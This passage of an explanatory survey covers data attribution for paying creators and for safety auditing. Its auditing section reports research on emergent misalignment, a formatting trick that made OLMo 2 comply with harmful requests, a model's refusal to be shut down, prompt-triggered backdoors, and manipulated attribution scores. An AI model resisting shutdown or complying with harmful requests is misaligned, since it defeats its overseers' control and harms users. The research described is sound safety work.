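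Producing something alone is a hypothetical threat for most creators, who have no model of their own. They can more easily decide whether to take part at all. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform with a budget $M$ and creators who each have a private cost $c_i$ of participating. One of their rules pays creator $i$ in proportion to the removal effect:

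$$p_i(S) = M\,\frac{v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})}{v(S)}.$$

Suppose that creators never lower the value of a group, that they add less to larger groups, and that each creator's cost $c_i$ is below $M$. Joining a group $S$ is then profitable for creator $i$ exactly when $v(S \cup \{i\})(1 - c_i/M) > v(S)$, so every profitable decision to join or leave raises $v(S)\prod_{i \in S}(1 - c_i/M)$. Because there are finitely many groups, these changes must eventually stop at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no creator wants to switch. If the platform divides its budget by Shapley shares instead, there may be no such equilibrium.

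With a budget of 6 and two interchangeable creators whose costs are 1 each, Shapley payments give each creator 3, and both stay. Removal-based payments give each nothing, so one leaves and the other collects all 6. The platform gets the same value with half the effort, but the creator who left was as useful as the one who stayed. Anagnostides and colleagues show that when costs are small compared with the budget, every equilibrium of the removal-based rule gives the platform at least about half the best value it could afford. Shapley payments have a similar guarantee under a weaker notion of equilibrium, so they need not be bad for the platform.

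Actual contracts suggest that individual creators are in a weak position. Of 73 data transactions in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026), only six mention sharing revenue with contributors. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) counts 24 major deals. Seven pay the people who created the data, and the rest pay only intermediaries, such as publishers and platforms. Journalists at *Le Monde* obtained 25% of the revenue through their union. These figures fit the calculation for interchangeable owners, but a simpler explanation is that a single creator's collection is often too small for an AI company to negotiate over.

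A rule for dividing credit within a fixed dataset also leaves out its effect on what people create next. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models creators who have strict property rights but face a buyer with a lot of market power. In the model, they invest less in quality than would be best for society, and the shortfall is worse for highly original creators than for those whose work resembles other people's.

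## Creator compensation: from an attribution score to a payment

Suppose the company has chosen a rule for dividing credit, such as Shapley shares, and has $1,000 to split among three musicians. One attribution method scores their catalogs 50, 30 and 20, and another scores them 90, 9 and 1. Both methods rank the catalogs in the same order, so an engineer tracing a fault would start with the same catalog. But if the company pays in proportion to the scores, the third musician gets $200 under the first method and $10 under the second.

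Payment needs calibrated scores, and rank-based tests don't measure calibration. How much an error matters depends on the payment rule. If the company divides a fixed pool in proportion to the scores, multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the payments, but adding the same number to every score does. For example, adding 100 to scores of 50, 30 and 20 changes the payments from a $1,000 pool from $500, $300 and $200 to $375, $325 and $300. If the company pays a set amount per point, both errors change the payments.

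Scores can also understate how much contributions differ, which makes payments based on them too even. *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing* (2026) considers paying the owners of 468 weather stations for readings that feed a forecasting model. Its scores concern the model's inputs, not its training data. Stations with higher scores were generally more useful, but the Gini coefficient of the scores, a measure of inequality, was only 0.56 to 0.73 times that of the stations' measured usefulness.

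### A fixed fee or a royalty

In the contract model of *What's a Credit Worth?*, let $a^*$ be a catalog's true contribution to a music platform's outputs over a billing period, and $\hat a$ the measured contribution. The informativeness of the measurement is

$$I = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a, a^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)},$$

which is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the measured one rises by one unit. If the measurement equals the truth plus independent noise, $I$ lies between 0 and 1.

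The platform offers a fixed fee $f$ and a royalty rate $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If revenue is $\pi$, the creator receives $f + \rho v$, where $v = \hat a \pi$. Creators dislike uncertain income, so they value a contract at its expected payment minus $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}$ times the variance of the payment, where $\alpha$ is their risk aversion. They accept any contract they value at least as much as their outside option, which is what they could earn without the platform.

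Under these assumptions, the platform maximizes its profit by paying only a fixed fee. A royalty makes the creator's income less certain, so the platform has to raise the fee to compensate for the risk, even though the catalog is worth the same to it under either contract.

The paper's case for royalties therefore needs another goal, which a regulator or auditor might have, that payments should follow contributions. It chooses $\rho$ to maximize

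$$\rho \operatorname{Cov}(v, a^*\pi) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\rho^2 \operatorname{Var}(v).$$

The first term is larger when payments move with true contributions, and the second subtracts the cost of the risk. The best rate is $I/\alpha$, clipped to $[0, 1]$.

Suppose a musician's outside option is worth $10,000 a month. Count money in thousands of dollars, and let $\pi = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$. The model measures contributions as deviations from their average, so the royalty can be negative in a bad month. If the true contribution has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3, then $I = 1/4$ and the royalty rate is 1/8. The payment has a variance of $4/64 = 1/16$, which costs the musician the equivalent of $62.50. The platform therefore has to pay a fixed fee of $10,062.50, compared with $10,000 if there were no royalty. With perfect measurement, the royalty rate would rise to 1/2.

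The musician is no better off with either contract than with her outside option, because the platform never offers more than it must. She gains from better attribution only if platforms compete for her catalog. In that case, she gets as much as the second-best platform could offer, and that platform earns nothing from improving its scores until it overtakes the leader. *What's a Credit Worth?* describes this as a cause of underinvestment. But according to its own proof, total welfare doesn't change until the second-best platform overtakes the leader, since the creator gains only what the leading platform loses.

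Royalties might also encourage musicians to make better music. When creators can choose their effort in the paper's model, the best rate for effort is about 0.98 for three example creators, compared with at most 0.378 under the rule based on informativeness. This is a stronger argument for royalties on future songs than on existing ones.

### What the catalog experiments measured

*What's a Credit Worth?* also measures how informative current scores are. It fine-tunes Stable Audio Open, a public music generator, on 475 tracks by 22 artists, then repeats the fine-tuning 22 times, leaving out a different artist's catalog each time. It defines a catalog's true contribution to a generated clip as the rise in loss on that clip when the catalog is left out. For 200 clips, it compares these contributions with scores from EKFAC, an approximation to influence functions, and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK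 for image and audio generators.

| Measure | EKFAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the true contributions | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Ordinary correlation | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Median size of scores relative to true contributions | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Catalogs whose scores moved in the wrong direction | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Catalogs with more signal than noise | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The two methods' scores differ in size by a factor of about 1,500, so a platform that paid a set amount per point would pay very different sums depending on which method it used. Neither method would be much use even for ranking the catalogs, because their rank correlations are similar and both close to zero.

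Some scores have the wrong sign, so the error differs between catalogs and dividing every score by the same number would not fix it. Correcting each catalog's score separately requires a model retrained without that catalog, and a platform that has that model can measure the catalog's contribution directly. The cap on the royalty rate also causes underpayment when scores are too small. If the scores in the numerical example were a thousand times smaller, the formula would give a rate of 125, but the cap would reduce it to 1 and the royalty would almost disappear.

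Under the paper's criterion, at most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough to make a royalty better than a fixed fee. That artist, a classical artist with 31 tracks, qualified only with D-TRAK and a risk aversion of 1 or less. EKFAC gave a classical catalog of the same size scores with the wrong sign, so the formula sets its royalty to zero. No artist qualified at a risk aversion of 2, but at that level the formula can't give a rate above 0.5 even with perfect scores.

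The scores closed only about 10% of the welfare gap between no attribution and perfect attribution. Closing half of it would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher.

A pilot with symbolic music, which represents notes instead of sound, had similar results. Researchers fine-tuned a music language model on work by 100 artists and generated 500 outputs per model. No artist qualified for a royalty under either TRAK or LoGra, a gradient-based method for large models. LoGra was clearly more accurate, and the two methods' scores differed in size by a factor of about $10^{13}$.

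The audio results may make attribution look somewhat worse than it is. The full model generated the clips, so almost any other model would probably predict them slightly less well, even one trained on the same 22 catalogs. This could partly explain why removing a catalog raised the loss in 97.6% of the 4,400 catalog-clip pairs, which the paper presents as a sign that its measure of contribution works. Part of the measured contribution could therefore be training noise, which no attribution method can predict. Retraining on all 22 catalogs would show how much.

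The experiment also measured informativeness across single clips, while payment under the contract covers a whole billing period. If errors are independent from clip to clip, they will largely average out over a month of outputs, which weakens the argument that royalties are too risky. Errors in scale or sign won't average out. The comparison also leaves out what the model had learned before fine-tuning, as does *GUDA*'s test on artistic styles.

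### Checking the scores

Creators can manipulate attribution scores to increase their pay, as Wang, Deng and colleagues found in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024). *What's a Credit Worth?* recommends that creators not report their own scores and that someone else oversee the calculation. But a platform that computes the scores has a reason to understate them, and a musician can't retrain the platform's model to check.

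Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, propose a way to check scores with much less computation than it takes to produce them. Their scores are the weights of a linear datamodel. They show that the scores can't be checked just by retraining on some random subsets of the data and seeing how well the scores predict the results. If the company halved every score before paying, it would save half the money without changing the order. The predictions would get worse, but the person checking them wouldn't know how good they could have been.

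In the three-document example, the best linear datamodel gives each document a weight of 3.5 and has a mean squared error of 3.25 over the eight subsets. If the company halves the weights and adjusts the constant term to keep the average prediction right, the error rises to about 5.55. An auditor who finds this error might think the data are simply hard to predict. She can detect the cheating only if she knows that an error of 3.25 was possible.

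The protocol therefore checks the gap between the error of the company's scores and the smallest possible error:

$$\operatorname{MSE}(\text{company's scores}) - \min_{w} \operatorname{MSE}(w) \le \varepsilon.$$

Working alone, the auditor can use an earlier algorithm to estimate the smallest error without finding the best scores, with a number of retrainings proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$. Karchmer and colleagues reduce this to $1/\varepsilon^2$ by having the company do some of the work, which the auditor spot-checks. Halving $\varepsilon$ then requires about four times as many retrainings instead of eight. Neither method needs more retrainings as the dataset grows. If the company cheats, the auditor will, with high probability, either reject the scores or still end up with nearly optimal ones.

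Each retraining still requires training a full model on the company's data. Few musicians could do this for a large model, though a regulator or collecting society might manage it for a smaller one. The protocol could also reject an honest company whose approximation is too far from the best scores. It verifies only datamodel scores, so if the contract promises Shapley shares, the payments can be wrong even when the datamodel is correct.

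*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* offers a simpler safeguard, a ledger that reveals any later change to a recorded valuation. This would stop the company from quietly changing a score, but it could still compute a bad one. The paper leaves for future work a cryptographic proof that would let a seller show that her data's value exceeds a threshold without revealing the data.

### What existing schemes pay for

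Most payment schemes avoid these problems by paying for something easier to count than influence. Under a flat license, the licensee pays for permission. *What's a Credit Worth?* gives the example of ASCAP and BMI, American collecting societies that sell blanket licenses for a fixed fee, without any attribution. Licenses for training can work the same way.

Permission to train can also be separate from permission to play or remix the music. In *Rights Before Code* (2026), the music company GRAI announces two agreements with the distributor MassiveMusic. Under one, rightsholders receive payment and usage reports when people play their tracks on GRAI's streaming service. The other covers an opt-in dataset for training GRAI's model and doesn't by itself authorize creative uses of the recordings or compositions.

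Contributor funds usually pay by volume. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) reports that the stock-image company Shutterstock licenses its collection to AI developers and shares part of the revenue with contributors in proportion to how much they supplied. Under such a rule, a musician with 12 of a fund's 1,200 songs would receive 1% even if the model learned nothing from them. Unlike a payment based on a removal effect, hers wouldn't shrink when other songs are similar to hers. But the rule encourages people to upload as much as possible, and Chaimanowong warns that they could fill the collection with AI-generated work.

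Collective licensing lets one organization negotiate for many creators, but the organization still needs a rule for dividing the money. SOCAN, a Canadian collecting society with more than 200,000 members, chose attribution. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) describes a partnership in which creators opt in and the company Musical AI estimates how much their works influenced each output. The reports can then be used in royalty calculations. Creators have not yet been paid, judging by the title of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026). In Korea, the largest songwriters' society introduced standards for registering AI-assisted songs in August 2026 and withdrew them 22 days later, according to The Korea Times' *Korean startup targets 'legal AI music' via copyright tracking* (2026).

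A settlement payment ends a legal claim and may also cover a license for future use. The Korea Times reports that Universal and Warner have settled with the music generator Udio, and that Warner has also settled with its rival Suno. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, in a new case over more than 60,000 recordings, according to Mint's *Record labels are in a spin over AI music*. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, regardless of how much the work influenced the model, so the theoretical maximum is about $9 billion.

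Realtid's *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik*, a Swedish report, says that artists and songwriters in Warner's settlement with Suno will be able to share revenue when their music is used. "Used" could mean that the model trained on a song, that a user supplied it as an input, or that the output resembles it. Each meaning requires a different measurement. Independent musicians face similar uncertainty. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reports that a deal between the AI company Sonilo and the distributor Symphonic promises payment for training but leaves open questions about royalties and consent.

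Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, argue for basing payments on the recordings a user chooses as inputs. They consider influence estimates too unreliable for royalties because only retraining can verify them. Most of the researchers work for Neutune, a company that sells an alternative to such estimates. Their system generates an instrumental part from existing recordings and logs which ones the user chose. One recording sets the timbre and playing style, and another can supply the harmony and rhythm. When the researchers replaced the recording that set the timbre, the new part's similarity to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, while its harmony still followed the original music.

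This counterfactual is much easier to test, because changing an input means generating the part again without retraining the model. But the record leaves out everything the model learned from its training data. Kim and colleagues suggest considering payment for training separately, and they search the outputs for copies of training tracks that the user didn't supply. Such copies can also infringe copyright. In a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA, a court held that Suno infringed copyright where its model had memorized and reproduced works, though the judgment isn't final. But a search for copies wouldn't credit a song that influences many outputs without appearing recognizably in any of them.

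Every scheme except a flat fee to a known seller also has to establish who owns each work. In *Content ARCs*, Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025) propose attaching a signed record of origin and a machine-readable license to each file, with automatic payment when somebody uses the file. Many websites strip this information, so the proposal also uses watermarks or fingerprints to identify copies. Lyrics quoted by fans in a forum archive would be harder to identify than copies of a recording. Balan and colleagues say that current causal methods for calculating influence-based royalties don't scale to the billions of items in a large training set.

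### Contribution and market harm

Musicians often want payment because AI-generated songs compete with theirs, which is a different complaint from not getting credit for a contribution. A songwriter whose songs the company never used can lose sales to the model, although the effect of removing them from the training data is zero. Measuring her loss requires comparing the actual market with one in which the company doesn't sell the model's songs, rather than comparing the model with one trained on different data.

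Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* how much contribution and harm can differ. In their economic model, two creators sell work of different quality through a platform. The platform also uses their work to train an AI that can produce exactly what each customer wants. The platform sets one price for the creators' work and another for the AI's. Creators leave if their income doesn't cover their costs, taking their training data with them.

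Suppose the two creators' work has qualities of 0.6 and 0.8, and that staying on the platform costs them 0.04 and about 0.053. The AI's quality is the average of theirs, 0.7, and creators receive half of any revenue they share in. The formulas of Luo and colleagues then give these results:

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, with payment for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
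| Price of AI work | None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Customers of the lower-quality creator | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Customers of the higher-quality creator | 45% | 40% | 5% |
| Customers of the AI | 0% | 40% | 95% |
| Lower-quality creator's income | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.166 |
| Higher-quality creator's income | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.185 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

If the platform doesn't pay creators for training, it has to keep their work cheap enough to sell, because otherwise the lower-quality creator would leave with her data. If it does pay them, her share of the AI revenue is enough to keep her on the platform, so the platform can raise the price of the creators' work and steer customers to the AI. Nobody buys the lower-quality creator's work any more, but she earns about four times as much. Customers lose almost all their surplus because the platform charges them the full amount that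 the AI's work is worth to them.

The lower-quality creator contributes the same 0.3 to the AI's quality whether or not the platform pays for training, but she loses a fifth of her customers in one case and all of them in the other. An attribution score based on her contribution would be the same in both cases. In this example, the payment more than makes up for her lost sales, but the amount comes from an equal split of revenue rather than a measurement of her loss.

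The threat to withdraw works only if creators can take their data back. Otherwise the platform has less reason to protect their sales even when it pays them nothing for training. Luo and colleagues also find that more accurate payments can hurt some creators. If the platform pays each creator according to her contribution to quality, a displaced creator whose data add little may no longer earn enough to stay, though she would have stayed under an equal split.

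In *What's a Credit Worth?*, harm to a musician's market lowers her payment, because the platform has to match only what she could earn without it, and that amount falls as AI-generated music takes her listeners. If competition from AI reduces those earnings from $10,000 to $6,000 a month, the platform's most profitable fixed fee also falls to $6,000, even if her catalog contributes as much to the model as before.

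## Safety auditing: effects of data on the rate of a behavior

The auditor wants to know whether the forum archive raised the share of conversations in which the company's model insults users. This makes her behavior measure an aggregate behavior, a property of the model over many prompts. For a prompt $q$ and a reply $y$, let $h(q, y)$ be 1 if the reply is insulting and 0 otherwise. Let $Q$ be the distribution of prompts she cares about, such as the ones users actually send, and let $p_\theta(y \mid q)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the reply $y$. If $A$ is the company's training algorithm, the expected rate of insults after training on $D$ is

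$$r(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim A(D)}\; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[h(q, y)\big],$$

an average over training runs, prompts and replies. If $G$ is the archive, its effect on the rate is

$$\Delta(G) = r(D) - r(D \setminus G).$$

This is the leave-group-out effect with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that the archive makes insults more common. The definition assumes that removing the archive leaves the rest of the data unchanged, an assumption that is false when the model generates part of its own training data.

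### One transcript and the rate

The auditor might start with the worst insult she has seen and trace it to its sources. An influence function would then estimate how each document affects the log probability of that one reply. To compare this with the rate, take a single trained model and write $r_\theta$ for its rate of insults. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

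$$\nabla r_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{q,\,y}\big[h(q, y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid q)\big].$$

The training data's influence on the rate depends on an average over all the insulting replies the model gives. The transcript contains only one of those replies, which the auditor picked because it was alarming rather than typical.

Suppose the model's insults come in 100 equally common wordings, which together make up 0.1% of its replies. One document doubles the probability of the first wording and eliminates the second. Attribution for a transcript with the first wording would rank this document very high, although it leaves the rate of insults at 0.1%. Another document raises the probability of every wording by 1% of its current value. It would hardly stand out for any single transcript. But 180 documents like it would raise the rate from 0.1% to 0.6% if their effects multiply.

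The leave-one-out effects of these 180 documents also add up to the wrong total. Removing one document lowers the rate by about 0.006 percentage points, and the 180 effects sum to 1.07 points, more than twice the 0.5 points the documents contribute together.

Grosse and colleagues' study of a model's refusal to be shut down shows how a single transcript can mislead. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages mostly shared short phrases with the reply. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and contained the word "existing". The most influential passages were related to the reply in theme only for the 52-billion-parameter model. Across all the queries, a few passages had much more influence than the rest, but the total influence was spread over many passages. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that typical behaviors don't come from memorizing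 a handful of texts. They could search only part of the training data, so they may have missed more influential passages.

### How many prompts and how many training runs

Suppose the true rate is 0.6% with the archive and 0.1% without it. The auditor has one model of each kind and gives each one $N$ prompts drawn at random from $Q$, with one reply per prompt. If $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the two rates, the standard error of the difference she measures is

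$$\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1 - r_1) + r_0(1 - r_0)}{N}}.$$

With 10,000 prompts per model, she can expect about 60 insults from the first model and 10 from the second. The standard error is 0.083 percentage points, so the true difference of 0.5 points is about six standard errors. With 500 prompts per model, she can expect an average of three insults from the first and 0.5 from the second. The first model would give no insults about 5% of the time, and the second would give at least one 39% of the time. She would have a 13% chance of counting no more insults from the first model, which was trained on the archive, than from the second.

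This calculation treats each model as if it represented every model its training data could produce. If the rate varies between training runs with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, and she tests $R$ models of each kind, the standard error becomes approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}{R} + \frac{r_1(1 - r_1) + r_0(1 - r_0)}{RN}}.$$

Say the rates vary by 0.3 points with the archive and 0.05 points without it:

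| Models of each kind | Prompts per model | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5.0 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts barely helps, because it only measures the same two models more precisely. The auditor learns much more by dividing the same 10,000 prompts among ten models. But each model requires its own training run, which for a large language model takes far more compute than generating replies.

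### Attribution scores for a harmful tendency

Researchers have tested attribution for aggregate behaviors mainly on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tried to make the behavior measure less dependent on the wording of a reply. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Earlier research had found directions among these activations that correspond to traits such as being "evil" or sycophantic. If $v$ is such a direction and $a_\ell(x; \theta)$ are the activations at layer $\ell$ for a text $x$, the new measure is

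$$B(x; \theta) = v^\top a_\ell(x; \theta).$$

It replaces the loss on an answer, while the rest of the influence function stays the same.

They also tested two shortcuts. Vector Filter scores a training example by how strongly its activations point along $v$. Projection Difference takes that score and subtracts the score of the reply the model would already have given, because an example that matches the model's current behavior won't change it much. Both can rank data before any fine-tuning. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter and 142 with Projection Difference, compared with about 1,160 for either kind of influence function, not counting the time needed to approximate the Hessian.

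Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on four datasets: political opinions, medical advice, computer code and solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was deliberately bad. They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, repeated the fine-tuning and had another language model score the replies from 0 to 100 for each trait.

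For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on everything. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10. The shortcuts also did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. For sycophancy in Qwen, however, Projection Difference did best on the opinions and medical advice data.

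In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter gave the best result. Training on only the 5% of conversations it rated safest achieved the same 67 with an "evil" score of 0.8.

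These scores don't quite measure what the auditor asked about. The queries were usually the five replies that the judge had rated most "evil", so the method still traces extreme cases, though by a trait instead of exact words. The average trait score isn't a rate either. An average of 2 could mean that 2% of replies score 100 and the rest score 0, or that every reply scores 2, and only the first resembles the occasional insults she noticed.

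Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, came closer to attributing an average. They asked a fine-tuned model 44 questions, collected ten replies to each and had a judge model, Qwen 3 32B, rate every reply from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). If $s_{qj}$ is the rating of reply $j$ to question $q$ and $\bar s_q$ the average rating for that question, they used a gradient of roughly the form

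$$\sum_q \sum_{j=1}^{10} (s_{qj} - \bar s_q)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_{qj} \mid q).$$

This estimates the gradient of the average rating, up to a constant factor. Subtracting $\bar s_q$ cancels what all the replies have in common, such as being in English, and leaves what distinguishes the harmful ones.

The training data consisted of three sets of about 5,900 examples of bad advice, on cars, careers and education. Most experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open model that gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before this fine-tuning. Paulo and colleagues estimated influence with EKFAC and with gradient similarity, which worked almost as well. As baselines they used random removal and WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. They then removed 20% of the data and retrained 12 times for each condition, varying the starting parameters and data order. For career advice, the shares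 of misaligned replies were:

| Data removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | Little change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Removing only part of a dataset can fail to reveal the effect of the whole. The full dataset raised the misalignment rate by at least 40 points, but removing a random fifth of it barely changed the rate. If the auditor had removed a random fifth of the forum archive and found no change, she might have wrongly cleared the whole archive.

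Examples with low influence could still be harmful. Models trained on 5% of the bad advice had misalignment rates between about 20% and 60%, depending on which 5% was selected. Part of the difference came from how well the models learned the bad advice itself. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice on the training topic slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

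In an equal mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random bad example above a random good one, was 0.9998, against 0.9171 for EKFAC. Yet removing the examples that EKFAC ranked highest lowered the misalignment rate slightly more than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest. As with documents that state a fact, the examples that look most relevant do not necessarily have the largest effect.

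The most influential examples also differed between models. All 11 models, from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, became misaligned on this data. For car advice, the influence rankings from two models usually had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, but for careers and education some correlations were negative. Rankings from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the disagreement. Filtering OLMo's data using another model's scores generally had a smaller effect than using OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than models from different families.

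Paulo and colleagues found no clear trait that the influential examples share. They had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the user's vulnerability. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. In one pair, though, the difference is plain. One of the most influential examples tells a customer service representative to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency, while one of the least influential recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

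This design works because the behavior is common. Twelve models with 440 replies each give 5,280 replies per condition, which is more than enough to measure a rate near 45%. If the rate were 0.1%, each condition would produce only about five misaligned replies on average.

### A tendency that nobody planted

In both studies, the researchers knew in advance that much of the data was bad. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, instead looked for the source of a fault in OLMo 2, a model whose developers have released its training data and checkpoints. They had trained it on 378,341 pairs of replies to favor the accepted reply in each pair over the rejected one. Another language model had graded the replies, and some of the accepted ones complied with harmful requests.

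The resulting model refused most harmful requests. But when a request also contained a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, the model complied about 7% of the time. To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in the model's activations between complying and refusing over 150 prompts that triggered the behavior. They ranked the training pairs by how closely the activation difference between the accepted and rejected replies matched this average.

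Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining lowered the rate to 2.9%. Swapping the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs lowered it to 1.7%. Only the first result is the effect of removing the data. Swapping also adds 30,000 examples that train the opposite preference, so it may be a better repair, but the larger drop overstates what the original pairs contributed.

The rates come from 120 prompts with 100 replies to each. Those 12,000 replies are less informative than one reply to each of 12,000 prompts would be, because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. The confidence intervals account for this by resampling prompts, but they don't include variation between training runs.

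### Filtering a category from pretraining

A company can also estimate $\Delta(G)$ without attribution scores by training one model with a category of text and another without it, then comparing their behavior.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of filtering out biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of this knowledge that scored each possible answer separately, and their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of related text, but they could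 still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

To keep the amount of training the same, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text with other text, some of which the models saw more than once. The comparison therefore measures the effect of training on biology text instead of more of everything else, which isn't quite $r(D) - r(D \setminus G)$. It may still be what a developer wants to know, because a developer who drops a source will usually replace it.

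Filtering training data may remove tendencies less effectively than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful behavior after safety training. They suggest that a model may need some exposure to bad behavior to learn to avoid it, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and removing them removes the knowledge. If they are right, removing a forum archive full of insults might not make the model more polite after safety training.

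Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a tendency directly. They asked whether text about AI systems, including stories about dangerous ones, makes models more likely to behave badly. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on four versions of the data. One was unfiltered, and another left out most discussion of AI. The other two added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The test consisted of 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of them, and the researchers held back the rest. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

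| Pretraining data | Questions related to the synthetic documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the closest to the auditor's counterfactual. Removing AI discussion lowered the rate by 14 points on the first set of questions. If the answers are independent, the standard error from sampling 2,671 questions is about 1.3 points. However, the researchers trained only one model per dataset, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Their error bars show only the variation between ways of phrasing the questions. They cite evidence that language-model training is fairly stable, which makes it less likely that the 14-point drop arose by chance. This evidence is weaker support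 for the six-point increase from adding documents about misaligned AI, which also vanished on the held-back questions.

After all four models had gone through the same fine-tuning and preference training, the one that had seen extra documents about misaligned AI now chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behavior easier to train away. Pretraining data can therefore affect a base model and the finished product differently, even in opposite directions, so auditors should compare models that have completed all stages of training.

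A filtering experiment measures the effect of the whole group of documents, including duplicates and interactions between documents, without the first-order approximation that attribution scores rely on. It also produces a model that the company can test for other things, such as general ability or how easily the behavior returns.

But the experiment doesn't show which documents in the group mattered, and the result depends on which documents the filter removes. Tice and colleagues' filter removed general discussion of AI along with stories about evil machines, so the 14 points can't be credited to the stories alone. Scores are useful for choosing a smaller group to test. Xiao and Aranguri used them this way, as did Paulo and colleagues, and in both cases the evidence that the chosen data mattered comes from retraining.

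### Objections to measured rates

A measured rate depends on the prompts, which may not elicit the behavior that matters. OLMo 2's developers could have tested thousands of ordinary harmful requests without discovering that a word limit made the model more likely to comply. If the auditor finds no insults in the responses to 10,000 prompts, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%, but only for prompts like the ones she used. She would miss a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase if none of her prompts contained it.

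Averaging can also hide a failure that the prompts do trigger. Suppose 2% of harmful requests contain a formatting instruction, and the model complies with 7% of those and none of the others. Its overall compliance rate is 0.14%, which may look acceptable even though anyone could raise it to 7% by adding the instruction. Measuring separate rates for different kinds of prompts would reveal the failure.

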